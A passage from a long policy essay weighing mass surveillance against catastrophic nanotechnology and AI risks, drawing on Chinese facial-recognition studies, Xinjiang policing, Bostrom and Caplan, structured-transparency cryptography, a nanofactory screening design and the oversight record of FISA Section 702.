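Freitas leaves open a hard case, in which resistance itself could destroy humanity. If any rebel could release something that killed everyone, people could no longer tolerate a few attacks to preserve their freedom. A justified rebellion would be as dangerous as an unjustified one. But a government that could reliably prevent such a rebellion might also be impossible to remove.

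In that case, the freedom to resist with such weapons is worth very little, since using them would kill the people the rebels hoped to free. The freedoms worth protecting are those that non-violent movements depend on, such as meeting, publishing and refusing to work. A government could in principle take away the weapons and leave those freedoms alone. But the dilemma returns in full if factory controls fail and only close observation of people's private lives can find the weapons.

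### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurements of whether automated surveillance helps a government control its people come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comb​ines data on local unrest across the country with police contracts for facial-recognition software. Police bought more of the software in the quarter after an episode of unrest, so simply comparing places with a lot of the software to places with little would be misleading.

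The economists used the weather to get around this. Conditions such as rain, thunder and visibility affect whether a protest goes ahead, particularly when there is unrest elsewhere in the country on the same day, and the police can't choose the weather. The economists tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places where the police already owned more of the software. Their basic result was, in simplified form:

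effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police AI)

All three quantities are in standard deviations, and police AI is measured relative to the national average. Favourable weather therefore had an effect of 0.92 where police had an average amount of the software, 0.69 (a quarter less) where they had one standard deviation more, and 0.46 where they had two more. An increase of one standard deviation in both the software and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half. Cameras without the software did not suppress unrest.

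Software bought by other government agencies had no significant effect, which suggests the result comes from policing, not from better-run local government. A year after buying the software, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits Drexler's mechanism, since a force with fewer patrol officers has fewer people who might refuse to act against a crowd.

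The basic estimate passes only the looser 10 percent test of statistical significance, although some versions with more controls pass the usual 5 percent test. The economists also say they do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI. And the evidence concerns local protests, so it does not show that surveillance can prevent a revolution.

They also found that repression funded better technology. Two years after winning a police contract that followed local unrest, firms were producing about 49 percent more software products and had become three times as likely to start exporting. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a press report that Uganda's government had used facial recognition bought from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on dissent after protests, and was considering linking the system to the tax authority and the immigration department.

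### Detention on a computer's advice in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, have used software to decide whom to investigate before any crime has been committed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarian rule, cites research describing this as a new form of "preemptive repression". Preventive policing against nanoweapons would work similarly, though for a different purpose.

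Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to Xinjiang's central database and described it in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The system flagged people who stopped using their phones, avoided their neighbours, often left by the back door or used an unusual amount of electricity. An agency looking for illegal nanofactories would also have good reason to check electricity use and secretive behaviour. It would collect much the same data, and whoever interpreted it would decide whether it suggested a weapon or religious belief.

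According to a leaked official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, about 64 percent, to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. Human review protects innocent people from false alarms only if the reviewers are willing to let them go, and these reviewers had orders to detain people in large numbers.

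Xinjiang is a poor example of machines replacing people, however. The government recruited tens of thousands of extra police and sent officials to stay in Uyghur homes. Surveillance also did not prevent all resistance. In November 2022, residents of Ürümqi, the region's capital, marched against the Covid lockdown after an apartment fire killed ten people. Protests spread to other cities, and the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within two weeks. Police then used phone data to trace protesters.

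All of these governments were authoritarian before they bought the software. London's police also use facial recognition, and Britain has not become a dictatorship. The evidence therefore suggests that surveillance makes an authoritarian government harder to resist, but we can infer much less from it about whether surveillance turns a democratic one authoritarian.

### How tyrannies have ended

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of a totalitarian state's fall. Domestic surveillance would do little to stop a foreign army, but it would make resistance harder. People disagree about whether it would help with succession.

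In his chapter on totalitarianism for Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection, the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks succession matters most. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions of their people starved. Change came from new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev began reforms he could not control.

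Caplan concludes that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but probably would not make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it didn't need a camera in every home. The real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, and Caplan thinks cameras would rarely expose them. He worries more about brain scans that could detect disloyal thoughts, genetic screening for conformity, and drugs that would keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

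Gorbachev's story suggests that Caplan underestimates surveillance. In his memoirs, Gorbachev says that on the night before he became leader, he walked in the garden with his wife and told her that they couldn't go on living like this. The couple avoided serious conversations indoors. A microphone around his neck would have recorded the remark, and rivals with access to the recording could have ended his career. Constant monitoring would not reveal a sceptic who never spoke, but few people keep their doubts to themselves for decades, and reformers need to find allies. It also matters who would be listening, because party leaders might exempt themselves from the system, as powerful people often do.

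Totalitarian states also existed alongside freer and richer ones. Party officials who travelled abroad could see that people lived better there, and some lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it fell behind its rivals. Caplan argues that a world government would remove both problems, because its leaders would have no better society to envy and no rival to overtake them.

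He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more at 5 percent. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. These are personal judgements with no model behind them, but they imply that most of the danger comes from political unification and very little from surveillance alone.

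That is awkward for Bostrom's proposal, which pairs surveillance with global governance strong enough to compel every state. Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that political progress might end for good if a sufficiently harmful ideology captured it. He told Caplan that a democratic world government might still be a better protection against a totalitarian one than the present system of states. He also suggested that one country could use a breakthrough in nanotechnology to subjugate the others. Caplan replied that nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. But if factories could copy themselves every day, a lead of a few weeks might be enough.

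This risk would be smaller under a narrower arrangement, in which an international body inspected nanofactories but national governments kept their own armies and police. Free countries would remain, and people elsewhere could envy them or escape to them. But the arrangement would also leave room for some government to cheat.

### Building the system before the threat

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to install surveillance cameras after somebody had built a nanoweapon, though people who fear tyranny might prefer to wait until then. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result in biology, and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The authorities might then have only hours or days to act.

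He also doubts that governments would act quickly once a danger became obvious. Decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them and he estimates that getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

The argument for building surveillance early is weaker for nanotechnology than for biology. No one can publish instructions for making a nanofactory from kitchen equipment, and experiments so far have placed only a handful of atoms. A government would probably see several stages of progress before private citizens could own an unrestricted machine. Since nanofactories could also make the cameras, a cautious government could start with the laws, courts and trained inspectors, which would take years to put in place, and leave homes without cameras in the meantime. This plan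 would fail if an unrestricted factory appeared suddenly and its design spread within days.

Bostrom's compromise is to build the system in advance but keep it on standby, without using most of its powers. He admits this would bring some of the harms of real surveillance and might make oppression more likely. He illustrates the danger by quoting Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance law, from a 2013 post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

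Sanchez was answering two fellow scholars at the institute who had defended the NSA's collection of phone records. He asked readers to imagine compulsory cameras in every home, which the police could switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials respected the law for many years, he argued, the system would be "difficult to dismantle" and too powerful if the wrong people gained control of it. Those people, in his account, might act out of panic or misplaced confidence as well as malice.

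The imagined cameras are almost identical to a system on standby. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism", a capacity built for limited use that a later ruler could use for total control. He accepts that building one is a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned". William Binney, a former NSA official, had used a similar phrase in *Wired* in 2012.

In the Chinese results, cameras did not suppress unrest until police added software to analyse the pictures. A ruler could install such software overnight, whereas putting cameras in billions of homes takes years. A network on standby would therefore make later abuse easy, even if the government that built it only recorded the pictures or never used the cameras.

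A dormant system would also be unreliable. Nobody can measure the software's false alarm rate without running it on ordinary people, and officers who never answer alarms do not learn to judge them. Regular tests would help, but frequent ones would amount to the surveillance that standby was supposed to avoid.

### How surveillance powers have grown

Sanchez's warning would matter less if limits on surveillance usually held. His post cites reviews by the US Justice Department's Inspector General, who found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to obtain call records. Agents had made false statements to phone companies and to the court that approves intelligence surveillance, and had improperly obtained journalists' records. Some superiors tried to hide the violations. The two scholars had challenged critics to name a single abuse. Sanchez replied that officials who misuse secret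 programmes do not publicize it, and that many abuses by American intelligence agencies stayed hidden for decades until a Senate committee exposed them in the 1970s.

Other powers grew without anyone breaking the rules. In Senate testimony that December, Sanchez (2013) described a pattern in which the public understood a new power to be broad but limited to particular targets, and the government later used it to collect records in bulk.

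Cheaper technology can have a similar effect. In Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* (2010), Sanchez argued that technical design often limits surveillance as much as the law does. He quoted a Sprint manager who said that the company's new website for police to locate phones by GPS had received 8 million requests in about a year, more than his team could ever have handled by hand. Sprint later explained that the figure counted individual location readings, often many for one phone, so far fewer than 8 million people were affected. Even so, the website removed a limit on surveillance, the staff's time, that no legislator had thought to put into law.

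These cases involve overreach by officials in a democracy, and none of them led to tyranny. They show that written limits weaken when officials want more information and collecting it gets cheaper. A permanent system would also have to stay safe from abuse through many changes of government. If a hostile ruler has a 1 percent chance of taking control each year, the chance over fifty years is about 40 percent. At 0.2 percent a year, it is about 10 percent. The right figure differs greatly between countries, and since the system would cover the whole world, some of its operators would be dictatorships from the start. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy worldwide, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024.

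### Whether a careful system would prevent a worse one

Bostrom makes a good case that refusing to build the system may not avoid the danger, because a frightened government might build a much worse one after the first attack. A careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt that worse system and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny.

Governments do act hastily after attacks. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of September 11. But in calmer times, Congress had already responded to earlier abuses by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required a special court to approve domestic intelligence wiretaps. After the attacks, President Bush secretly authorised surveillance without the court's approval. The court itself later approved the bulk collection of phone records.

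The older law did not prevent the emergency programmes, though it may have made them easier to challenge and correct later. A carefully designed surveillance system for nanoweapons might do better, since officials in a crisis would have less reason to bypass a system that already watched everyone. But because it watched everyone, it would also give them far more power if they decided to ignore its rules.

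Bostrom's reply is also more persuasive to people who already expect an attack, because the careful system would exist whether or not a crisis came, while the hasty one would exist only after a crisis. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an attack frightening enough to produce a hasty system, and a 30 percent chance that such a system would lead to tyranny. Without the careful system, the risk of tyranny is then 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3). The careful system would reduce that risk only if its own chance of leading to tyranny were below 6 percent, less than a fifth of the hasty system's. If a crisis were almost certain, the careful system would only need to be slightly safer than the hasty one.

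### Comparing catastrophe with tyranny

Bostrom adds that a net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting if the system protected civilisation. Caplan agrees in principle that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without decisive action. But he thinks people have often exaggerated the dangers they wanted to fight and underrated the option of doing nothing.

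Their disagreement fits a simple rule. The system is worth having only if:

fall in catastrophe risk > (rise in tyranny risk × relative badness of tyranny) + everyday costs

Relative badness is how bad tyranny would be compared with catastrophe, so 0.5 means half as bad. Suppose surveillance lowers the chance of catastrophe over fifty years by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of lasting tyranny by 3. The table leaves out the everyday harms of surveillance.

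| Relative badness of tyranny | Harm from the added tyranny risk | Benefit | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 points | 2 points | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 2 points | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2.4 points | 2 points | No |
| 1.5 | 4.5 points | 2 points | No |

The answer changes when tyranny is two-thirds as bad as catastrophe. Two people who agree on every fact about the technology could reach opposite conclusions because one thinks tyranny is half as bad and the other thinks it is four-fifths as bad.

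The historical evidence doesn't show which of them is right. By the estimates Caplan uses, the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist governments killed about 110 million civilians, or roughly 4 percent of the world's population in 1950. Compared with the 15 percent in Bostrom's definition of devastation, that gives a relative badness of about 0.3. But the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in three years, and killing the same share of the world's population would pass Bostrom's threshold. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might even be worse than extinction. Much depends on how long the tyranny would last, which depends in turn on whether surveillance would prevent it from ending in the ways earlier tyrannies did.

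The everyday burden of surveillance can also change the answer. By the earlier calculation, reducing the risk of devastation by one percentage point is worth about 22 days of life for each person alive. A two-point reduction over fifty years would be worth 44 days per person, or about 21 hours for each year of surveillance. If the average person would give up one day of life a year to be free of the system, that burden alone would outweigh the benefit. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, the benefit would be nearly seven times as large, even ignoring future generations.

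The two risks also affect each other. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news. A tyrant's surveillance agency might hide its own failures for the same reason, making an attack more likely to succeed. But Stalin's government built nuclear weapons remarkably quickly once he made them a priority, so a tyrant who took nanoweapons seriously might suppress them well.

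Nobody can measure either the 2-point drop in catastrophe risk or the 3-point rise in tyranny risk, but the rule shows how much a better design would help. Leaving aside everyday harms, if safeguards against capture cut the rise in tyranny risk to 1 point without weakening the protection, the system would be worth having unless tyranny were more than twice as bad as catastrophe.

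## Designing limits on the watchers

Structured transparency, a term Drexler proposed, is an attempt to build safeguards against capture into a surveillance system. According to *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), a system has this property to the extent that it enforces fixed rules about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. The secret ballot is an ancient example, because officials can publish the result without revealing how anyone voted.

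### A scanner that reports one fact

In the 2018 talk *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel imagines a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. An officer who opens the bag will also see the owner's letters and medicines. If a trained dog sniffs it instead, the officer learns only whether to open it, and the owner can hear whether the dog barked.

A railway station could use a scanner that shows a green light or a red one. Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, and the scanner would need all of them:

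- Input privacy means that the guard never sees inside the bag.
- Output privacy means that the light gives nothing else away. A scanner that turned red for nitroglycerin, which is both an explosive and a heart medicine, could reveal that a passenger was ill.
- Input verification means that the guard can be sure the scanner examined this passenger's bag and not a decoy.
- Output verification means that an outsider can check that the scanner ran the right test, for instance by sending through a dummy bomb.
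- Flow governance settles who may change what the scanner looks for.

A one-word answer can still be wrong. In a 2011 experiment, Lisa Lit and colleagues had dog teams search a church that contained no drugs or explosives, after leading the handlers to expect some. The handlers reported alerts in 123 of the 144 searches. Either the dogs picked up on their handlers' expectations, or the handlers saw alerts that never happened.

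Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles to building such systems. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Useful facts also tend to come with irrelevant ones, so a barman checking whether a customer is old enough to drink sees everything else on her driving licence too. And an overseer who checks for misuse usually has to see the data, so somebody then has to watch the overseer.

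Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) lists controls that a designer could combine. Software can remove names, block forbidden questions, open records only during a set period, or require several people's agreement before it reveals anything sensitive. A query budget limits how much investigators may ask. At 1,000 people a day, they would need about 22,000 years to look up everyone on Earth. The budget has to count people rather than searches, because one search in the NSA's phone-records programme could reach a million numbers, so 1,000 searches could have covered up to a billion.

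### What the tools do and how ready they are

Encrypted computation lets a computer work on data that its operators cannot read. Homomorphic encryption allows one computer to calculate directly on encrypted numbers. Secure multiparty computation divides the data among several parties, whose fragments reveal nothing on their own. Three colleagues can use this second method to find their average salary. Each splits her salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the numbers she holds. Adding the three sums and dividing by three gives the average, without anyone having to reveal her own salary.

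Garfinkel gives a police example in which a man robs three banks. Detectives would traditionally collect the records of the phone masts near each bank, which cover tens of thousands of people, and look for a name that appears in all three sets. Researchers showed in 2014 how detectives could obtain only the names that appear in all three.

In 2020, Trask and colleagues wrote that the field lacked the general-purpose software it needed for widespread use. Some of the technology has since reached ordinary phones, where Apple began using homomorphic encryption in 2024 to recognise landmarks in people's photographs without seeing the pictures. Calculating on encrypted data still usually takes thousands of times as long as on ordinary data, unless the operator has special chips. That is too slow for continuous video from every home, but not for comparing one design file with a list.

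A processor with a sealed compartment, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, is much faster. But in 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from such compartments in Intel and AMD chips, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This would be a serious weakness in a machine that an attacker keeps at home.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation followed the rules without revealing the data. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved in less than 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had run correctly. That is far too slow for live video, but it could be fast enough for a nanofactory that takes hours to make a product. South's MIT doctoral thesis, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), combines such proofs with encrypted computation and sealed processors to run and audit AI models.

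Differential privacy protects people in published statistics by adding random noise, so that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of each possible result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the change is at most about 10.5 percent. If an agency used this setting to publish the number of households with alarms in a city, the count would be wrong by about ten households on average. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census. The method can help the public monitor an agency, but the agency cannot use it to find a weapon-maker, because it hides each person's contribution.

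Splitting a key takes little computation and is well understood. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To let any two of five officials recover a secret number, the designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each official a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the number, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require three officials, the designer uses a parabola instead.

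An audit log can record searches in a chain, where each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the one before. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain, and outsiders who hold a copy will notice. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to expose forged website certificates.

### One design for home nanofactories

If a regulator applied these tools to restricted nanofactories, each machine would test its own jobs, and nobody outside would see a design unless the test raised an alarm.

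| Step | What is revealed, and to whom | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The machine stores the design file and a record of what it builds | Nothing leaves the machine | An owner who feeds its sensors false readings, or a manufacturer who adds a hidden connection |
| Before each job, a sealed processor tests the design for a few forbidden functions | The owner learns whether the job can start | A designer who splits a weapon into harmless-looking parts, or an official who adds another target to the test |
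| If the design fails, the machine pauses and sends an encrypted report to five independent bodies | The bodies learn that a machine somewhere has raised an alarm | An owner who blocks the connection |
| If three of the five agree, they unlock the suspicious part of the design | A technical panel sees that part, without the owner's name | Three bodies acting together, or a panel member who copies the design |
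| If the panel finds a weapon, a second vote unlocks the address | The police learn the address and the reason | Officers who use the visit to look for something else |
| A log records every version of the test, every vote and every disclosure | The public sees totals, and owners see their own entries after a delay | Officials who use a route that the log does not cover |

Each machine would also send a fixed-size message once a day, whether or not it had raised an alarm, so that an eavesdropper could learn nothing from the traffic.

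The pause is a large advantage over cameras. Treder's factory could make a weapon overnight, but reviewers can take as long as they need while a machine is locked. If a billion machines each did one job a day and the test wrongly stopped one job in a million, the panel would receive up to 1,000 harmless designs a day without learning whose they were.

Requiring more votes prevents more unjustified disclosures but also blocks more justified ones. Suppose each of the five bodies wrongly approves 10 percent of unjustified requests and wrongly refuses 10 percent of justified ones. A three-vote rule would let through 0.9 percent of unjustified requests and block 0.9 percent of justified ones. Requiring all five votes would let through only one in 100,000 unjustified requests but block 41 percent of justified ones. These figures assume that the bodies make their errors independently.

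### Getting past the test

Anyone who owns a nanofactory also has a copy of the test. Trying out disguised weapons on the machine would be risky, because each failure would raise an alarm. But if an attacker could extract the test from the sealed processor, they could try millions of disguises on their own computer and give the factory only one that passed.

Apple came close to deploying a system like this in 2021. Its phones would have compared photographs with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and each fingerprint had to come from at least two organisations in different countries. Apple could have unlocked the matching pictures only after about 30 matches. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted the matching program from Apple's software and made pairs of unrelated pictures that it treated as identical. Critics also warned that governments would demand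 that Apple search for other kinds of picture. Apple said it would refuse, but it abandoned the plan in December 2022.

Secret detection rules are harder to evade, but Garfinkel notes that the public cannot check whether they are fair or accurate. He points to Joshua Kroll's 2016 work, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to show, without disclosing the details, that an agency is still applying the rules the public approved. These proofs cannot show that the rules will catch weapons, so experts whom the public trusts would still have to read and test them. A regulator could publish the forbidden functions, such as self-copying, and keep the exact detection method secret.

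A narrow test will also miss weapons that its designers did not imagine. Drexler's sketch for domestic threats is broader. AI systems inside a secure boundary would examine rich sources of information and follow any clue, but they could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about each case, and more if the evidence was strong. This would probably catch more unforeseen weapons than a fixed list would. But it would gather data that the nanofactory design would leave in people's homes, and anyone who took control of the boundary would have all of it. A factory that built only approved products would also stop unfamiliar weapons, but it would block unfamiliar inventions too until somebody had reviewed them.

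### Governments that change the system

A government could add banned books to the list of forbidden designs. To make this harder, every machine could run the same version of the test that checks for those designs, with a public fingerprint, and accept changes only if several bodies signed them. Citizens would at least notice that the test had changed. But a legislature could order the bodies to sign and make it a crime to explain why.

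A government could also take over the bodies that hold the keys. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found little value in the phone-records programme. That left the board with one member and no quorum. If one president can dismiss all five key-holders, that president in practice controls all the keys. Courts, opposition parties and foreign institutions would be harder to capture together, though a government could still replace the machines.

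A bad ruler could also leave the careful system alone and build a second one with ordinary cameras, which cryptography cannot prevent. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and warn that somebody could analyse people's online activity with perfect encryption and still use the results to manipulate them. The design therefore reduces the danger of turnkey totalitarianism mainly by leaving less equipment for a bad ruler to inherit.

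The same tools might help with inspections of government laboratories. Many states have resisted such inspections to protect their secrets. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limited inspections of missile sites and let satellites see into their silos. Trask and colleagues mention research that uses ideas from cryptography to verify nuclear warheads without exposing secrets about them. *Defense-favoured coordination* suggests that people could share sensitive information with a secure AI intermediary without fear of wider disclosure. Such a system might read a laboratory's files and report only whether it found a nanoweapon programme. Rival states would first have to agree on whose chips and software to trust, and the inspected state could keep its most incriminating files elsewhere.

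### The oversight record of Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a long-running example of layered oversight. Since 2008, it has let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search its share of the collection for Americans by name. A special court approves the rules each year. The FBI must have specific facts suggesting that a search will find foreign intelligence, and it must avoid retrieving more than necessary.

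The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces how well the FBI followed the rules for its searches. Auditors found few problems in the early years, but from about 2016 they reported a growing number of improper searches. Many were run in large batches, so one bad decision could affect many people. In 2018, the court found that the FBI's practice was inconsistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI then required staff to give written reasons, often from a drop-down list. In 2020 and 2021, staff still ran searches without proper grounds on people arrested around protests, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress.

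Some of the violations happened because the FBI's system searched Section 702 data by default, so staff who didn't opt out sometimes searched it without realising. The FBI later reversed this default and tightened approvals and penalties, and in 2024 Congress wrote many of the new rules into law. Searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet that gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent. At that rate, about 80 of the searches in 2025 broke the rules. The Inspector General found that most of the recent violations were slips such as typing errors, but declined to conclude from one year's data that the problem was over.

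The official counts leave out an unknown number of searches. The FBI had an "Advanced Filter Function", which Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) describes as a menu for picking out the communications of particular people in contact with foreign targets. Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024 and concluded that using it amounted to a new search. Until then, nobody had counted or audited those searches, or recorded the reasons for them. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, calls the true number of searches in 2024 "likely unknowable". It also cites press reports that the FBI, NSA and CIA kept using similar tools.

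Supporters of the programme read the evidence differently. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises a report by the privacy board's staff, who found 98.5 percent compliance and learned of several threats to life that searches for Americans had helped to stop. According to the post, the FBI now records use of the filter as multiple searches. But Wyden (2026), a senator who has read the court's secret opinion of March 2026, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses". Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement while the opinion is secret. Even so, the filter shows how the log in the nanofactory design could fail, because officials can record every search faithfully and still use a tool that they do not classify as a search.

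The auditors themselves have been vulnerable. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which opened in 2020, has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 the FBI told its staff that the office would lose its separate status. Self-reporting is a poor substitute for auditing. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FBI relied on self-reporting to detect breaches of the rules for another kind of inquiry, even though the FBI believed that self-reporting missed some breaches (GAO, 2026).

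Oversight can also make investigators too cautious. Several witnesses told the Inspector General that FBI staff might now be avoiding searches they should run. In a search for replicators, missing a single lead because of such caution might be fatal.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power, but officials may look for another way to keep it. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because existing court orders remain valid until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The current orders last until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). By 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, or whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans. Brookings' *A key intelligence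 law expires in April* notes that courts disagree on whether the Constitution already requires one. In June, two Senate committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

### Systems that spread to new purposes

Section 702 has also gained new uses. The court had approved collection on foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Congress added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence in 2024, and the court approved targeting procedures for it in April 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The 2024 law also widened the range of companies that must hand over data, but it banned most FBI searches that seek only evidence of a crime. All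 of these changes were public and lawful, and overdose deaths were a serious reason to add drug trafficking. A monitoring system for nanoweapons would face similar requests, each for a good cause, to look for drugs, untraceable guns or pirated designs.

British local councils stretched their powers further. In 2008, Poole council used a surveillance law best known for its role against terrorism and serious crime to follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful, and Parliament later made councils get a magistrate's approval for such surveillance.

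Singapore's contact-tracing system is a closer precedent, because its designers tried to protect privacy. During the Covid pandemic, phones and tokens running TraceTogether recorded which devices were nearby. The encrypted records stayed on the device unless the user tested positive and uploaded them. A minister said in June 2020 that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, another minister told Parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal code, and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, the government passed a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

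TraceTogether kept data out of a central database, but the data still existed, and a general police power overrode the promise. Deleting records quickly, or never making them, is stronger protection. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that when an American grand jury demanded information from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, the company could supply only the date an account was created and the date it last connected. A nanofactory could likewise delete each design that passed the test. Investigators would have no old files to search after an attack, but a later government could not look back to see who had printed leaflets. That government could still order the machines to report future leaflets, but it could not use them to listen to conversations if they had no microphones.

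## Applying the argument to artificial intelligence

Much of the argument about nanofactories reappears in debates about AI, which already exists. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology founder Alexandr Wang, argues that AI could let small groups mount attacks that once required a state. Its main example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise when it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway. The sect might have killed far more if an AI system had guided it through designing a pathogen, finding materials and spreading the pathogen. In Bostrom's terms, a technology that made this easy would create a Type-1 vulnerability. The paper's evidence is that some AI systems without safeguards already outscore experts on virology tests. However, these tests measure knowledge, and making a weapon also requires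 equipment, materials and practice.

AI also makes mass monitoring cheaper. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, notes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the American government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of video analysis fell as fast, a model that cost $1 per hour of footage would fit within Bostrom's budget of 1.6 cents an hour in less than two years.

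The third worry is that AI could concentrate power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that one to ten people might control a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt development of such systems. They mainly fear that nobody would control a superintelligence and that it would cause human extinction. They also list advanced nanotechnology among the things it might invent, so AI could lead to nanoweapons sooner.

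### Chips, developers, conversations or everyone

A government that accepted these arguments would still have to choose what to watch.

| What the authorities watch | Who comes under observation | What they could learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Owners of large groups of AI chips | Where the chips are, and whether they are training a new model | Small groups of chips, and misuse of models that already exist |
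| Developers | Thousands of specialists | Whether someone is working on forbidden methods | Unknown researchers and secret state projects |
| Users' conversations | Everyone who uses a company's models | What people ask for, including medical and political questions | Anyone who runs a downloaded model |
| The whole population | Everyone | Nearly everything people do and say | People whose behaviour looks ordinary |

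Monitoring chips intrudes least on private life, and inspectors can sometimes do it without seeing any data. With the algorithms of 2025, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one. If inspectors connect the chips with slow cables, the owner can run existing models but can't train large new ones. This is a physical version of structured transparency, because the inspectors don't need to see the chips' data.

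Monitoring developers affects more people, and the number depends on whom the authorities choose to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A watchlist of a few hundred names would be manageable, but it would need to be much longer if a talented outsider could do the dangerous work.

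Many AI companies already check conversations for signs that a user is trying to make a biological weapon. It is unclear how much these checks miss. They invade users' privacy more than chip monitoring does, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and politics. False alarms would lead reviewers to read innocent people's conversations. Some users would avoid sensitive subjects, as some Wikipedia readers seem to have done after the Snowden disclosures.

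### The training chokepoint

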